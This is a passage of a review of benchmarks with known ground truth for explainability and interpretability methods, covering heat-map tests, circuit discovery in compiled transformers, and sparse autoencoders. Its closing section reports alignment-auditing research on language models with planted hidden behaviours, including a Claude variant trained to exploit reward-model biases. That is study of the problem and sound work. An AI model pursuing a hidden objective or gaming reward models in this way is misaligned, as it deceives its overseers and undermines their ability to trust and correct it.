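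Lee and colleagues list a ground truth for AND and for OR but not for Boolean formulas in general, even though the user writes the formula and the network computes it exactly. Knowing a computation completely does not always determine one correct score for each feature.

In another of their networks, a feature can be informative when its value is zero, such as a heart rate of 0. A method that multiplies the network's sensitivity to a feature by the feature's value gives a feature with a value of zero no importance. In a third kind of network, some features cancel others. For example, a normal temperature suggests low risk unless the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug.

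### FunnyBirds and its extension

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) applied the removal definition to trained networks in *FunnyBirds*. They created 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, and trained networks to tell them apart. The training data also included birds with missing parts, so when a beak is removed, the change in output reflects the missing beak rather than an unfamiliar kind of image.

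The 50 species are a random selection from 2,592 possible combinations, so a few parts are often enough to identify a bird. The remaining parts are redundant, as in the OR example, and removing one may change little. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their one-part-at-a-time measure treats the network as if it processed each part separately, though it may not, so they also run tests that keep or delete several parts together.

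Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of explanation method and network. The methods tended to find the important parts but were bad at ranking them. All scored poorly on (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between attributed and measured importance, and a random order would score 0.5. Hesse and colleagues suggest that either the methods are at fault or one score per part is too simple to describe these networks. The ranking of the methods also changed from one network to another.

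BagNet, a network that classifies small patches of the image and adds up the results, scored best overall. Its explanations may well be more faithful. But because it handles patches almost independently, it also fits the assumption behind the measure better than other networks do, which could explain some of its lead.

ProtoPNet did much worse. It explains its answer by pairing patches of the new picture with similar-looking patches from the training data. Of 1,000 patches examined, only 510 shared a bird part with the patch they were paired with, and about a quarter did not touch any bird part.

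In September 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the approach to three other types of data. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, which left 47 distinguishable species, and turned each silhouette into a time series by tracing its outline and recording the distance from the centre at each point. The third type is tabular data based on the sine function above. They tested nine methods, though not all on every type. The table gives the similarity between attributed and true importance, where 1 is a perfect match.

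| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tabular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions | – | 0.386 | – |
| T-SHAP, windows | – | 0.424 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

Gradient measures how sensitive the network is to a tiny change in each feature. DeepLIFT compares activations with those for a reference input. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by switching features on and off, and T-SHAP is a version for time series. RISE averages the output over many random masks. LORE fits simple rules to the network's behaviour near the input.

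Much of Gradient's 0.980 score comes from how the test defines removal. It takes a feature's true importance to be the effect of lowering that feature by 0.01, which is almost exactly what a gradient measures. Integrated Gradients, with its starting point at zero, measures a feature's whole contribution. For the sum a(x) at the input (1, 0.5, 0.5), it would give the exact effect of setting each feature to zero but would get a similarity of only 0.36, compared with 0.99 for Gradient. The tabular results therefore rank the methods partly by whether they measure the effect that the testers chose.

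On silhouettes, a second measure reverses the order. It scores how well a map separates relevant from irrelevant pixels, where 0.5 is chance. LIME, which had the lowest similarity, scored 0.93, while Gradient and Integrated Gradients scored 0.50 and 0.51. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME and KernelSHAP first divide the picture into regions, which separates the bird from the background, but then distribute importance wrongly among the bird's parts. Someone who wants to locate the bird would choose LIME, but neither measure identifies a method that reliably shows which part mattered most.

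KernelSHAP's result of 0.007 on time series is probably due to its set-up. It treated each of up to 1,251 points as a separate feature, and the researchers gave it only a small reference set to save computing time. The time-series classifier was also poor, with an F1 score of 0.63. The researchers argue that this does not matter because the ground truth comes from what the network does rather than what it should do. That is right in principle, but methods might do better on a network that had learned the task properly.

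### XAI-TRIS and the problem of suppressor variables

A model can depend on a feature that is unrelated to its target. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives a minimal example. The target z is either 1 or −1. One sensor measures the target plus noise, x₁ = z + η, and another measures only the noise, x₂ = η. On its own, x₂ is useless for predicting z, but the model f = x₁ − x₂ cancels the noise and recovers z exactly. A feature like x₂ is called a *suppressor variable*. In a photograph, part of the background might be a suppressor variable if it shows how strong the light is, because a network can use it to correct the brightness of the object.

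If z = 1 and η = 0.7, the model computes 1.7 − 0.7 = 1. Setting x₂ to zero changes the output to 1.7, so the removal definition gives x₂ an importance of −0.7. Wilming and colleagues derive formulas for several popular methods in a more general version, where both features contain noise with correlation c. If the noise is equally strong in both, the best linear model gives the suppressor −c times the weight of the informative feature, and most of the methods also give it some importance. The "pattern" method, which uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output, gives it none. In simulations with linear data, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that LIME, SHAP and several other methods also gave importance to suppressors.

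Whether this is an error depends on how the tester defines ground truth. Wilming and colleagues require that an important feature be statistically associated with the target, and x₂ is not. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that without this requirement, an explanation that tells people what to change to get a different result may name a suppressor. Changing the suppressor would alter the model's output without affecting anything in the real world. But the model does use x₂, so an explanation that left it out would be unfaithful. If a network relies on suppressors, no method can score perfectly on both this kind of test and a removal test like FunnyBirds.

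Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built a larger image test on the stricter, data-based notion. Their networks classify small pictures that contain a T-shaped or L-shaped block pattern, as in the game Tetris, on a noisy background. There are four tasks:

- In the linear task, a T appears near one corner or an L near the opposite corner.
- In the multiplicative task, the shape changes the strength of the background noise instead of being added to it.
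- In the rigid task, the shape can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations.
- In the XOR task, both shapes appear, and the class depends on whether they are both bright or both dark, or one of each.

Each task has three backgrounds: independent noise, smoothed noise and photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a background pixel carries information about the noise underneath the shape and can act as a suppressor.

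Clark and colleagues tested 16 methods on three types of network and found that no method was best overall. Scores were mostly lower on smoothed noise than on independent noise. Networks with almost the same accuracy could yield very different maps. On the rigid task with smoothed noise, a fully connected network reached 99.5% accuracy and a convolutional network 100%, yet the explanations for the convolutional network matched the shapes much better. The fully connected network may use more of the background, in which case its maps could be faithful.

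On smoothed noise, a Laplace filter, which is a simple edge detector with no access to the network, outperformed nearly all the explanation methods in the rigid and XOR tasks. One likely reason is that the researchers smoothed the background far more than the shapes, so only the shapes had sharp edges. They also caution that the shapes in the rigid task stood out unusually clearly. Since a method can score well here without any information about the network, the filter's success is a reason for caution about the test as much as about the explanation methods. Those methods may also have lost points for marking background pixels that the networks did use, because these pictures contain suppressors.

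The XOR task also shows a difficulty in the definition. All four combinations of bright and dark are equally common, so the brightness of the T alone is unrelated to the class, just as x₂ alone is unrelated to z. Each is useful only in combination with another feature. Yet Clark and colleagues count the XOR shapes as important, because they are associated with the class "by construction", and suppressors as unimportant. That may match what most users want from an explanation, but it makes the correct answer depend on the designers' intentions as well as the statistics.

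### SMERF: from simple rules to natural backgrounds

*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) presents SMERF, a benchmark that varies the difficulty in steps and is therefore a small staged validation itself. Its images show up to three white objects on a black background: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. A network with a *simple* rule relies on one object, such as "answer 1 if the large box is present". A network with a *complex* rule relies on several, such as "if the large box is present, answer according to the small box, and otherwise according to the letter".

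The researchers test each network on every combination of objects, including pictures that differ in only one object, to confirm that it has learned the intended rule. This rules out that the network relies on the wrong object, but it could still rely on only a corner of the right one. They measure the share of a map's total attribution that falls on the relevant objects, and count more than 0.5 as a success. The large box fills only 2.4% of the picture, so a method can fail this test and still do far better than chance.

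Kim and colleagues show the drops between steps in charts, and the threshold gives the clearest comparison.

| Rule and background | Result |
|---|---|
| Simple, black | Most methods exceed 0.5 on average. One version of DeepLIFT succeeds on every combination that includes both relevant and irrelevant objects |
| Complex, black | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the related method LRP barely reach 0.5 on average. Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP drop further |
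| Simple, photographs of baseball stadiums | On its worst combination of objects, every method is far below 0.5 |
| Complex, photographs of baseball stadiums | Worst-case scores are lower again, but the drop from simple to complex is smaller than on black |

Some methods did poorly even with a simple rule. Gradient, one of the few methods to pass a well-known test on randomised networks, did not succeed on any combination. The better methods also lost accuracy when irrelevant objects appeared in the picture, although the network's rule had not changed.

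The researchers used somewhat larger networks for complex rules because smaller ones could not learn them. The difference in size does not explain the drop, which also appeared when they used the same standard architecture for simple and complex rules. On the stadium photographs, two of the complex-rule networks were only 93% accurate, so part of the drop there may be due to their not having fully learned their rules.

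A more serious doubt is whether the attributions treated as correct for complex rules are right. Under the rule above, a picture with only the large box and the letter B should have all its attribution on the box, since the letter does not affect the answer. Almost all methods did worst on this case because they marked the letter. But a network could process the letter first and then override it when it detects the box. The letter might then still shift the network's output score slightly without changing its answer, and a map that marked the letter would be partly right. The answer in this picture also depends on the absence of the small box, which a heat map cannot show.

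Kim and colleagues conclude that results on black backgrounds are roughly an upper limit for what a method will achieve in more realistic conditions. In their appendix, random-noise backgrounds also lowered scores, though less than the stadiums did. Hesse and colleagues, however, tried photographs and textured parts in FunnyBirds and found their results largely unaffected. The findings may differ because SMERF counts any attribution on the background against a method, while the main FunnyBirds comparison only ranks the bird's parts against one another. The performance lost with added realism may therefore depend on the measure as well as the method.

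### Photographs with a planted cue

Other tests use real photographs and give up some of this control. *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026) reviews 16 image tests with artificial ground truth and describes several ways to build it.

CLEVR-XAI uses networks that answer questions about rendered scenes of three-dimensional shapes, which fall between drawings and photographs in realism. Testers choose the questions so that they know which objects matter, and the same picture can have a different correct map for each question.

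To build their benchmark, Yang and Kim paste an object, such as a dog, into a photograph of a scene, such as a bedroom. They train one network to name the object and another to name the scene. A good method should put more attribution on the dog for the network that names objects than for the one that names scenes. The test only compares the two attribution maps, so testers don't have to know how much attribution the dog should get in either.

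Mosaic tests place photographs of different classes side by side and check how much of the attribution for "cat" falls on the cat pictures. They work with any existing classifier without retraining. But the network usually hasn't been trained on mosaics, so it may show the erratic behaviour that *AttributionLab* simulated. It may also use a neighbouring picture as evidence. One research group dealt with this by modifying the networks so that the pictures could not influence one another's classes.

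Zhou and colleagues relabeled photographs so that an accurate classifier had to rely on an added cue. Besides the watermark described earlier, they used blur, pixel noise, and changes in brightness and hue. They then measured the share of attribution that fell on the altered region.

Heat maps show some of these cues more clearly than others. A watermark has a location, and marking that location gives a user most of what they need to know. Blur, however, affects a region that also contains ordinary content. If a map marks a blurred wing, it doesn't show whether the network is using the blur or the wing. A tester who added the blur would count this as a success, but a user who didn't know about the blur would probably conclude that the network recognises wings.

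In SMERF, Kim and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients maps for networks that followed different rules on the same pictures. Nearly every object was highlighted on every map, so a viewer could not have worked out which rule a network followed. In one picture, the large box looked most important even for two networks whose rules did not involve it there. The testers could still calculate the share of attribution on the relevant object, because they knew which object that was. A method can therefore have a respectable average score but be little help to someone looking for a cue they don't already know about, and finding such cues is the main reason to inspect a natural model.

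### What the recent benchmarks say about current methods

The 2026 review by Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart covers 32 explanation methods and finds no consensus on how to test them. Twelve of the 16 tests only mark each pixel as relevant or irrelevant. Just three assign more detailed importance values or signs, and all three use artificial images. Every test built from real-world images has only binary ground truth, so none of them measures how important each part of an image is. Hesse and colleagues found every method they tested weak at estimating this.

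This weakness appears to persist in the newest results. No method in the September 2026 extension did well on all the types of data it was tried on, and Gradient scored near-perfectly on one type but at chance level on another. However, the extension mostly tested older methods with default settings, and *AttributionLab* shows that settings can matter a lot. Better-chosen baselines and pixel groups might raise some of the scores considerably.

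Known targets already help find such problems. While running their unit tests, Lee and colleagues discovered that a popular library's implementation of a method did not behave as expected. On a natural model, that error could easily have been mistaken for a surprising fact about the model.

For now, the safest way to use a heat map is as a suggestion about where to look. If it marks a watermark, a user can remove the watermark and run the network again to see whether the output depends on it. The map's ranking of features deserves much less trust, and a feature it leaves unmarked may still matter. Both inputs of the OR function, for example, matter even when their removal scores are zero.

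## Circuit discovery in transformers built to a known design

Circuits are harder to check than heat maps because testers can't see what a network's internal components are for. Researchers used to test circuit methods mainly on circuits that people had worked out by hand. The best known is the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in the small language model GPT-2. It handles sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. For example, the next word after "Mary and John were thirsty, so John handed a drink to" should be "Mary".

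*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) re-examined that circuit and found that some components outside it affected the answer more than some inside it. One component in the first layer, which the original study had not examined, changed the answer 99.9% of the time. A discovery method whose result differs from such a circuit may therefore be right. The alternative is to build a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, around a circuit chosen in advance.

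### Compiling a program into weights

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in its input. Attention layers move information between positions, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers compute new information at each position. Every layer adds its result to the lists, where later layers can read it.

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, wrote a compiler that turns short programs into working transformers. One of their programs computes, at each position, the fraction of symbols so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program marks each "x" with 1 and every other symbol with 0, then averages the marks up to each position. Tracr compiles it in six steps:

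1. It draws the program as a graph of operations.
2. It works out which values each variable can take.
3. It translates each operation separately. Operations on a single position become MLP blocks, and averages over several positions become attention blocks.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers so that each comes after the blocks it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own place in the list of numbers.
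6. It writes out the weights.

The compiled model keeps 14 numbers per position. Twelve hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. One MLP layer computes the mark and the next attention layer averages it, while the other two layers do nothing.

In a compiled model, unlike one produced by ordinary training, most weights are zero and each variable has its own place. Trained networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which researchers call *superposition*. A discovery method might therefore succeed on a compiled model only because the variables are separated, or fail because it relies on something that only trained networks have. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating such tests as a minimum bar, not a full validation.

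They also tried to make their models more realistic by training a compression step that forces the variables to share space. The "x" model still worked with 6 numbers per position instead of 14. A compressed sorting model also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. It apparently stored each symbol's target position as a single number instead of using a separate slot for each possible position. The program was therefore no longer an exact description of the model, which is a risk whenever training is used to make a target more realistic.

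### Swapping internal states

Researchers use *interchange interventions* to test whether a trained network follows a design. They run the network on one input, the source, and record a component's activity. They then run it on another input, the base, but replace that component's activity with the recorded activity. They make the corresponding swap in the design and check whether its output matches the network's.

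Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes AND. In the design, one variable holds the first input, another holds the second, and the output is true if both are 1. The network has two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1, which is correct for all four possible inputs. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), swapping h₁ should also give "true", because the first variable in the design becomes 1 and the second is already 1. But in the network, h₁ becomes 0.45 and h₂ stays at 0.5, so the sum is 0.95 and the output is "false".

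The network normally gets (1, 1) right only because each unit also carries a little of the other input, which raises the sum to 1.05. It gives the correct output for every input but doesn't keep the two inputs separate as the design does. Of the 32 possible swaps, 26 (81.25%) give matching outputs.

*Interchange intervention training* uses the mismatches as a training signal. For each base b and source s, it compares the design's output after a swap with the network's:

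loss = Σ Loss(design(b, with V from s), network(b, with the components for V from s))

V is a variable in the design. In the AND example, a single update was enough to make all 32 swaps match.

This training never swaps components that have no counterpart in the design, so they can still influence the output. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a design that computes 3x + 2 and a network that adds up the values of three nodes, of which only node A should belong to the circuit. Suppose A computes 3x, node B computes x + 2 and node C computes −x. For x = 1, the sum is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5, as the design requires. If A's value comes from a source with x = 5, the sum is 15 + 3 − 1 = 17, which also matches the design. The network therefore passes every test of A. But if B's value comes from the source instead, the sum changes from 5 to 3 + 7 − 1 = 9, although B should make no difference.

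Their *strict* version adds a second loss, which penalises any departure from the correct output for the base input when a component outside the circuit is swapped. In the example, B and C would have to stop varying with x, though they could still contribute a constant, such as the 2.

### How well the known circuits are known

*InterpBench* consists of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained in this way. Eighty-five implement programs compiled with Tracr, and one implements a simplified IOI circuit. The main experiments use 16 of the program-based models, which perform tasks such as removing repeated symbols or detecting spam keywords. Swapping a single component outside the circuit changed almost nothing in these models, whereas some outside components had large effects under the original, non-strict training.

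Setting components outside the circuit to zero, however, often changed the output. In one model, the median such component changed it 75% of the time. This may not matter much, since zero can be a value that the component never takes, and removing a constant can disrupt a network that depends on it.

Gupta and colleagues got a result that is harder to dismiss when they replaced all the outside components with their average values at once. If those components were really constant, this would have changed nothing, because a constant equals its own average. Instead, accuracy on the classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%, depending on the model. In the model that computes the fraction of "x", no output stayed within the allowed error of 0.05, though 84% stayed within 0.25.

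Gupta and colleagues point out that such a drastic intervention can put any network into an unusual state. Because training had swapped only one outside component at a time, small individual effects may also have added up, or the components may have backed one another up. For 69 later models, the researchers swapped a random half of the outside components together to discourage backups. In the 16 models they tested, the evidence for the circuit is strong for single swaps but weaker for larger ones.

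### Five discovery methods compared

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods by how well they ranked the connections in each model. A method's score is the probability that a randomly chosen connection in the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one outside it, so a random ranking would score about 0.5. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) works backwards from the output and drops each connection whose removal makes little difference. The table compares ACDC with the other four methods, and its third column gives the probability that ACDC's score on a randomly chosen model is higher than the other method's score on a randomly chosen model.

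| Method | How it finds the circuit | Probability that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing, components | Learns which components it can switch off without changing the output | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | Does the same for connections | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | Uses gradients to estimate the effect of every swap at once | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
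| EAP with integrated gradients | Averages gradients over several steps for a better estimate | 0.56 | 0.10 |

Earlier tests had not shown a difference in performance between ACDC and subnetwork probing. They covered only a few tasks, and some used circuits that people had worked out by hand as the correct answers. The new result shows that testing on known circuits can detect a difference that tests on uncertain circuits miss.

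However, part of ACDC's lead over the component version may come from the scoring. The component version selects components, but the scoring is based on connections, so Gupta and colleagues counted every connection between two selected components as selected. The connection version doesn't need this conversion and scored nearly as well as ACDC. The evidence that ACDC is better at finding connections is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is better at finding components.

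### Checking whether a stage is realistic

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether their models are a good substitute for ordinarily trained ones. They trained networks of the same size on the same tasks in the usual way, then ran ACDC on these networks, the compiled models and their own models. They replaced everything ACDC had rejected with average values and measured the remaining accuracy at different ACDC thresholds. This test doesn't require knowing the correct circuit, so it also works on ordinary networks.

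The accuracies for their strictly trained models correlated at 0.80 with those for the ordinary networks, compared with 0.57 for the compiled models. The non-strict models reached 0.86, which would fit a trade-off between control and realism, but the researchers consider the difference too small to interpret. The strict models' weights, unlike the compiled model's, were also distributed much like those of an ordinary network.

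The same check would work for other stages and other kinds of explanation. A tester runs the method on the known targets and on ordinary ones that do the same task, then compares a result measurable on both. For heat maps, this could be the drop in a classifier's output as the highest-scoring pixels are removed. If the method behaves differently on the two kinds of target, its success on the known ones is weak evidence that it works on the ordinary ones.

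Such a check has to be repeated for each type of method, because a set of models can be realistic enough to test one method and unfair to another. Gupta and colleagues inspected their models by hand and found very small gradients, possibly because they had trained the models until they passed every swap. They suggest that this could explain the poor results of EAP and subnetwork probing, which rely on gradients. Neither the distribution of weights nor the ACDC comparison had revealed the problem. ACDC works by intervention and hardly depends on gradients.

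The ordinary networks were tiny transformers, each trained on one algorithmic task, so the check provides no evidence about language models that have learned thousands of tasks at once.

### Does failure here predict failure on large models?

Gupta and colleagues describe their benchmark as a "worst-case analysis" and argue that a method that can't find the right circuit in such small models won't give faithful results on state-of-the-art language models. This would follow if the small models were easier in every respect that matters to the method, but the small gradients show that they may not be.

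Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, provide data to test the argument. They compared circuit methods on four natural language models with between 117 million and 8 billion parameters. Since nobody knows the correct circuits, they kept only the connections that a method ranked highest and replaced the rest with their activity on an altered input, such as one with a different name. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer was left:

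f = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

Here m is the difference between the model's scores for the right answer and for the answer to the altered input. If f = 1, the circuit has the same m as the full model. The final measure averages the distance between f and 1 over many circuit sizes, so 0 is best.

Mueller and colleagues also trained one model with a known IOI circuit, following Gupta and colleagues' approach. The table compares all their methods on the same task in this model and two natural ones. Higher is better in the first column of numbers, and lower is better in the other two.

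| Method | Known circuit | GPT-2 | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP with integrated gradients, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, optimised values | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP, altered input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP with integrated gradients, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
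| Component attribution with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Component attribution | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

EAP with integrated gradients on activations is best or nearly best in all three columns, and plain component attribution does badly in all of them. But exact patching, which measures each connection's effect instead of estimating it, came last on the known circuit and first on GPT-2. EAP did worst of the five methods in Gupta and colleagues' comparison, yet on the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 it reached 0.01 on both IOI and arithmetic. So by this measure, a method can do badly on the small models and still do well on much larger ones.

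In the table, the method ranking on the known circuit has a rank correlation of about zero with the ranking on GPT-2, but 0.65 with the ranking on Qwen-2.5. The correlation between the two natural models is only 0.47. These numbers are rough because they cover just ten methods, and exact patching strongly affects them. Still, they suggest that rankings may fail to carry over between natural models, not only from synthetic models to natural ones.

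Exact patching's score of 0.28 is also odd, because a random ranking should score about 0.5. Reversing the method's ranking would give 0.72, about as good as most of the others, so it seems to have found real information about this circuit but ranked it backwards. Mueller and colleagues note that they could run this method on only a small number of examples, and that measuring connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

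The natural-model measure is biased towards methods that replace rejected connections with their activity on an altered input, because it uses the same kind of replacement. EAP did better with altered inputs than with average values on both natural models, but slightly worse on the known circuit. A low distance also doesn't prove that a circuit is correct, since different circuits can sometimes preserve the same behaviour.

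Newer methods have mostly been developed against the natural-model measure. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used it. Two approaches did particularly well, one that averaged the rankings of several methods and one that discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. None of the new entries has a score on the known circuit, so it is unclear whether they find more of the right connections or just circuits that score well on the natural-model measure.

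*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) argues that both benchmarks are too controlled to reveal much about frontier models. In its competition, participants predict whether a model that solves an olympiad problem will also solve altered versions of it. Their predictions can be checked without knowing any circuit, but a correct prediction doesn't show that a method has identified the mechanism.

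### Sparse autoencoders on synthetic features

Before tracing a circuit, researchers often want to split activations into meaningful parts. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept, but for a real language model they have no correct dictionary to compare the learned one with.

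Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, therefore generate artificial activations from 16,384 known features. Each activation has 768 numbers and is a sum of the features that are active:

a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is its strength and b is a constant. Because there are far more features than dimensions, their directions overlap. Some features are much more common than others, and many form hierarchies in which a feature like "dog" can be active only when "animal" is.

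The best autoencoders reached an F1 score of about 0.88 at detecting when their features were active. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974, so the activations did contain the information. The "matching pursuit" autoencoder, which picks its directions one after another, reconstructed the activations best but found poor features. When the researchers made the features overlap more, its reconstructions improved while its features got worse, apparently because it was using accidental overlaps to reconstruct the activations.

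Several of these rankings match those on real language models. In both settings, "Matryoshka" autoencoders, which must reconstruct the activation from small parts of the dictionary as well as from all of it, find good features despite weaker reconstructions. Matching pursuit reconstructs activations well but finds worse features in both, and two other leading types, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, perform about equally to each other in both.

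Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make a similar argument to Gupta and colleagues: a type of autoencoder that fails their test is unlikely to work on real models. Their argument is more convincing because autoencoders assume that features are directions, and the test is built to make that true. But the researchers still had to choose how many features there are and how strongly they overlap and correlate, and they acknowledge that nobody knows the right values for a language model. If they made the test harder than reality in one of these respects, a method could fail it and still work on a real model.

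These choices can greatly change how the types of sparse autoencoder rank. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, uses 3,200 features in only 100 dimensions, where random directions overlap more. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained 67% to 73% of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. TopK, a simpler type, recovered nearly all of them in one of the two settings.

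Researchers can also use known features to check which quality scores to trust on real models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 autoencoders on the synthetic activations and compared their scores on common tests with how well they recovered the true directions. One test, sparse probing, checks whether a classifier can detect a concept from a few dictionary entries. Its scores mostly rose with true quality, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 on a mixed set of concepts.

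Another test, spurious correlation removal, checks whether deleting dictionary entries removes a classifier's bias. At the test's standard setting, a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 entries deleted instead of 10, better autoencoders tended to score worse (correlation −0.64). Chanin found a similar problem on the language model Gemma 2, where this version of the score fell as autoencoders trained for longer.

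The two kinds of evidence do not always agree. Scores on a third test, targeted probe perturbation, also got worse with training on Gemma 2 when the test deleted 500 entries, yet on synthetic data this version had a correlation of 0.60 with the recovery of true directions. Tests in which a language model describes an entry in words can't be checked on synthetic data at all, because they need features that mean something and the synthetic features are only random directions.

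When Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka autoencoders on Gemma 2, different scores gave almost unrelated rankings. Scores on real models are therefore too noisy to check whether the synthetic ranking is right about small improvements. The synthetic and real rankings have been shown to agree only on large differences between types of autoencoder.

### Concepts in natural models

Interchange interventions can test features in natural models too, if researchers have a hypothesis about what the features represent. Mueller and colleagues use the carried 1 in addition as an example. The base is 17 + 25, which requires a carry, and the source is 30 + 47, which does not. If a set of features represents the carry, replacing their values in the base with those from the source should change the model's answer from 42 to 32.

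On Llama 3.1, features from a method trained with the help of the hypothesis gave the predicted answer in 65% of cases at the best layer, compared with 58% for individual neurons and 55% for autoencoder features. Across the benchmark, autoencoder features were no better than neurons. This fits the synthetic results, where classifiers trained with labels also beat autoencoders. The figures for the carry may be low because the methods missed the right features, or because the model does not add numbers in this way.

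Many concepts may also need more than one direction. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on concepts with many members, such as animals and countries. It pushed the model's activations towards points from each method's representation of a concept, then checked whether the resulting text covered the concept and stayed on topic. Flat regions with several dimensions and their own centre worked better than single directions, mostly because of the centre. No method consistently beat asking the model to write about the concept.

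The synthetic benchmarks for autoencoders give each feature a single direction, so they can't test how a method handles features with more complex shapes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add such features, but expect that scoring autoencoders on them will be difficult.

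## Language models with planted behaviours

The networks with known circuits are tiny, and the synthetic activations do not come from a language model. To get a known answer in a language model of realistic size, researchers train a specific behaviour into the model and check whether someone else can find that behaviour. They call such a model a *model organism*.

### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran a test of this kind. Four teams investigated the variant of Claude trained to appease the biases of reward models, without knowing its hidden objective. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

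The game shows whether auditors missed something, which an ordinary audit cannot do because nobody has a list of what there was to find. But a team can play it only once, and expert auditors are scarce. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. A single agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and it often lost because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning.

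Anthropic used the same game to develop the agents and to test them, so these rates may be too high. The researchers also warn that planted behaviours may not resemble the ones that real models acquire.

### How researchers plant a behaviour

Suppose researchers want a model that favours Italian food. They usually do it in one of three ways:

- They train the model to imitate *example conversations* in which an assistant recommends Italian dishes whenever food comes up.
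- They train it on *documents*, such as news articles and advertisements, that convey the preference indirectly.
- They train it on *preference pairs*, two answers to the same question, so that it becomes more likely to give the answer with the Italian dish.

In these tests, an auditor finds the planted behaviour by describing it, and doesn't have to explain how the network produces it. Tests differ in how much they demand. In some, the model hides a single secret word that the auditor must name. In others, a language model grades the auditor's description from 1 to 5, or passes the auditor if any of ten guesses is right.

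Testers also need to check that the planting worked, because if a model hardly shows its planted behaviour, a tool that finds nothing may well be right. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used preregistered criteria to screen publicly released models with planted behaviours, and kept only those that showed their behaviour clearly enough compared with the original model.

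### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is a copy of a language model, trained to answer questions about activations, such as "Is this positive sentiment?" Natural language autoencoders, by contrast, describe an activation without being given a specific question.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, feed an activation v from the target model into the oracle at a placeholder in its prompt. They add v to the oracle's own activation h at that position, rescaled to the same length:

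h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The oracle learns from about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about the instructions a model has received, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. The activations in all three tasks come from the ordinary model, which has no planted behaviour.

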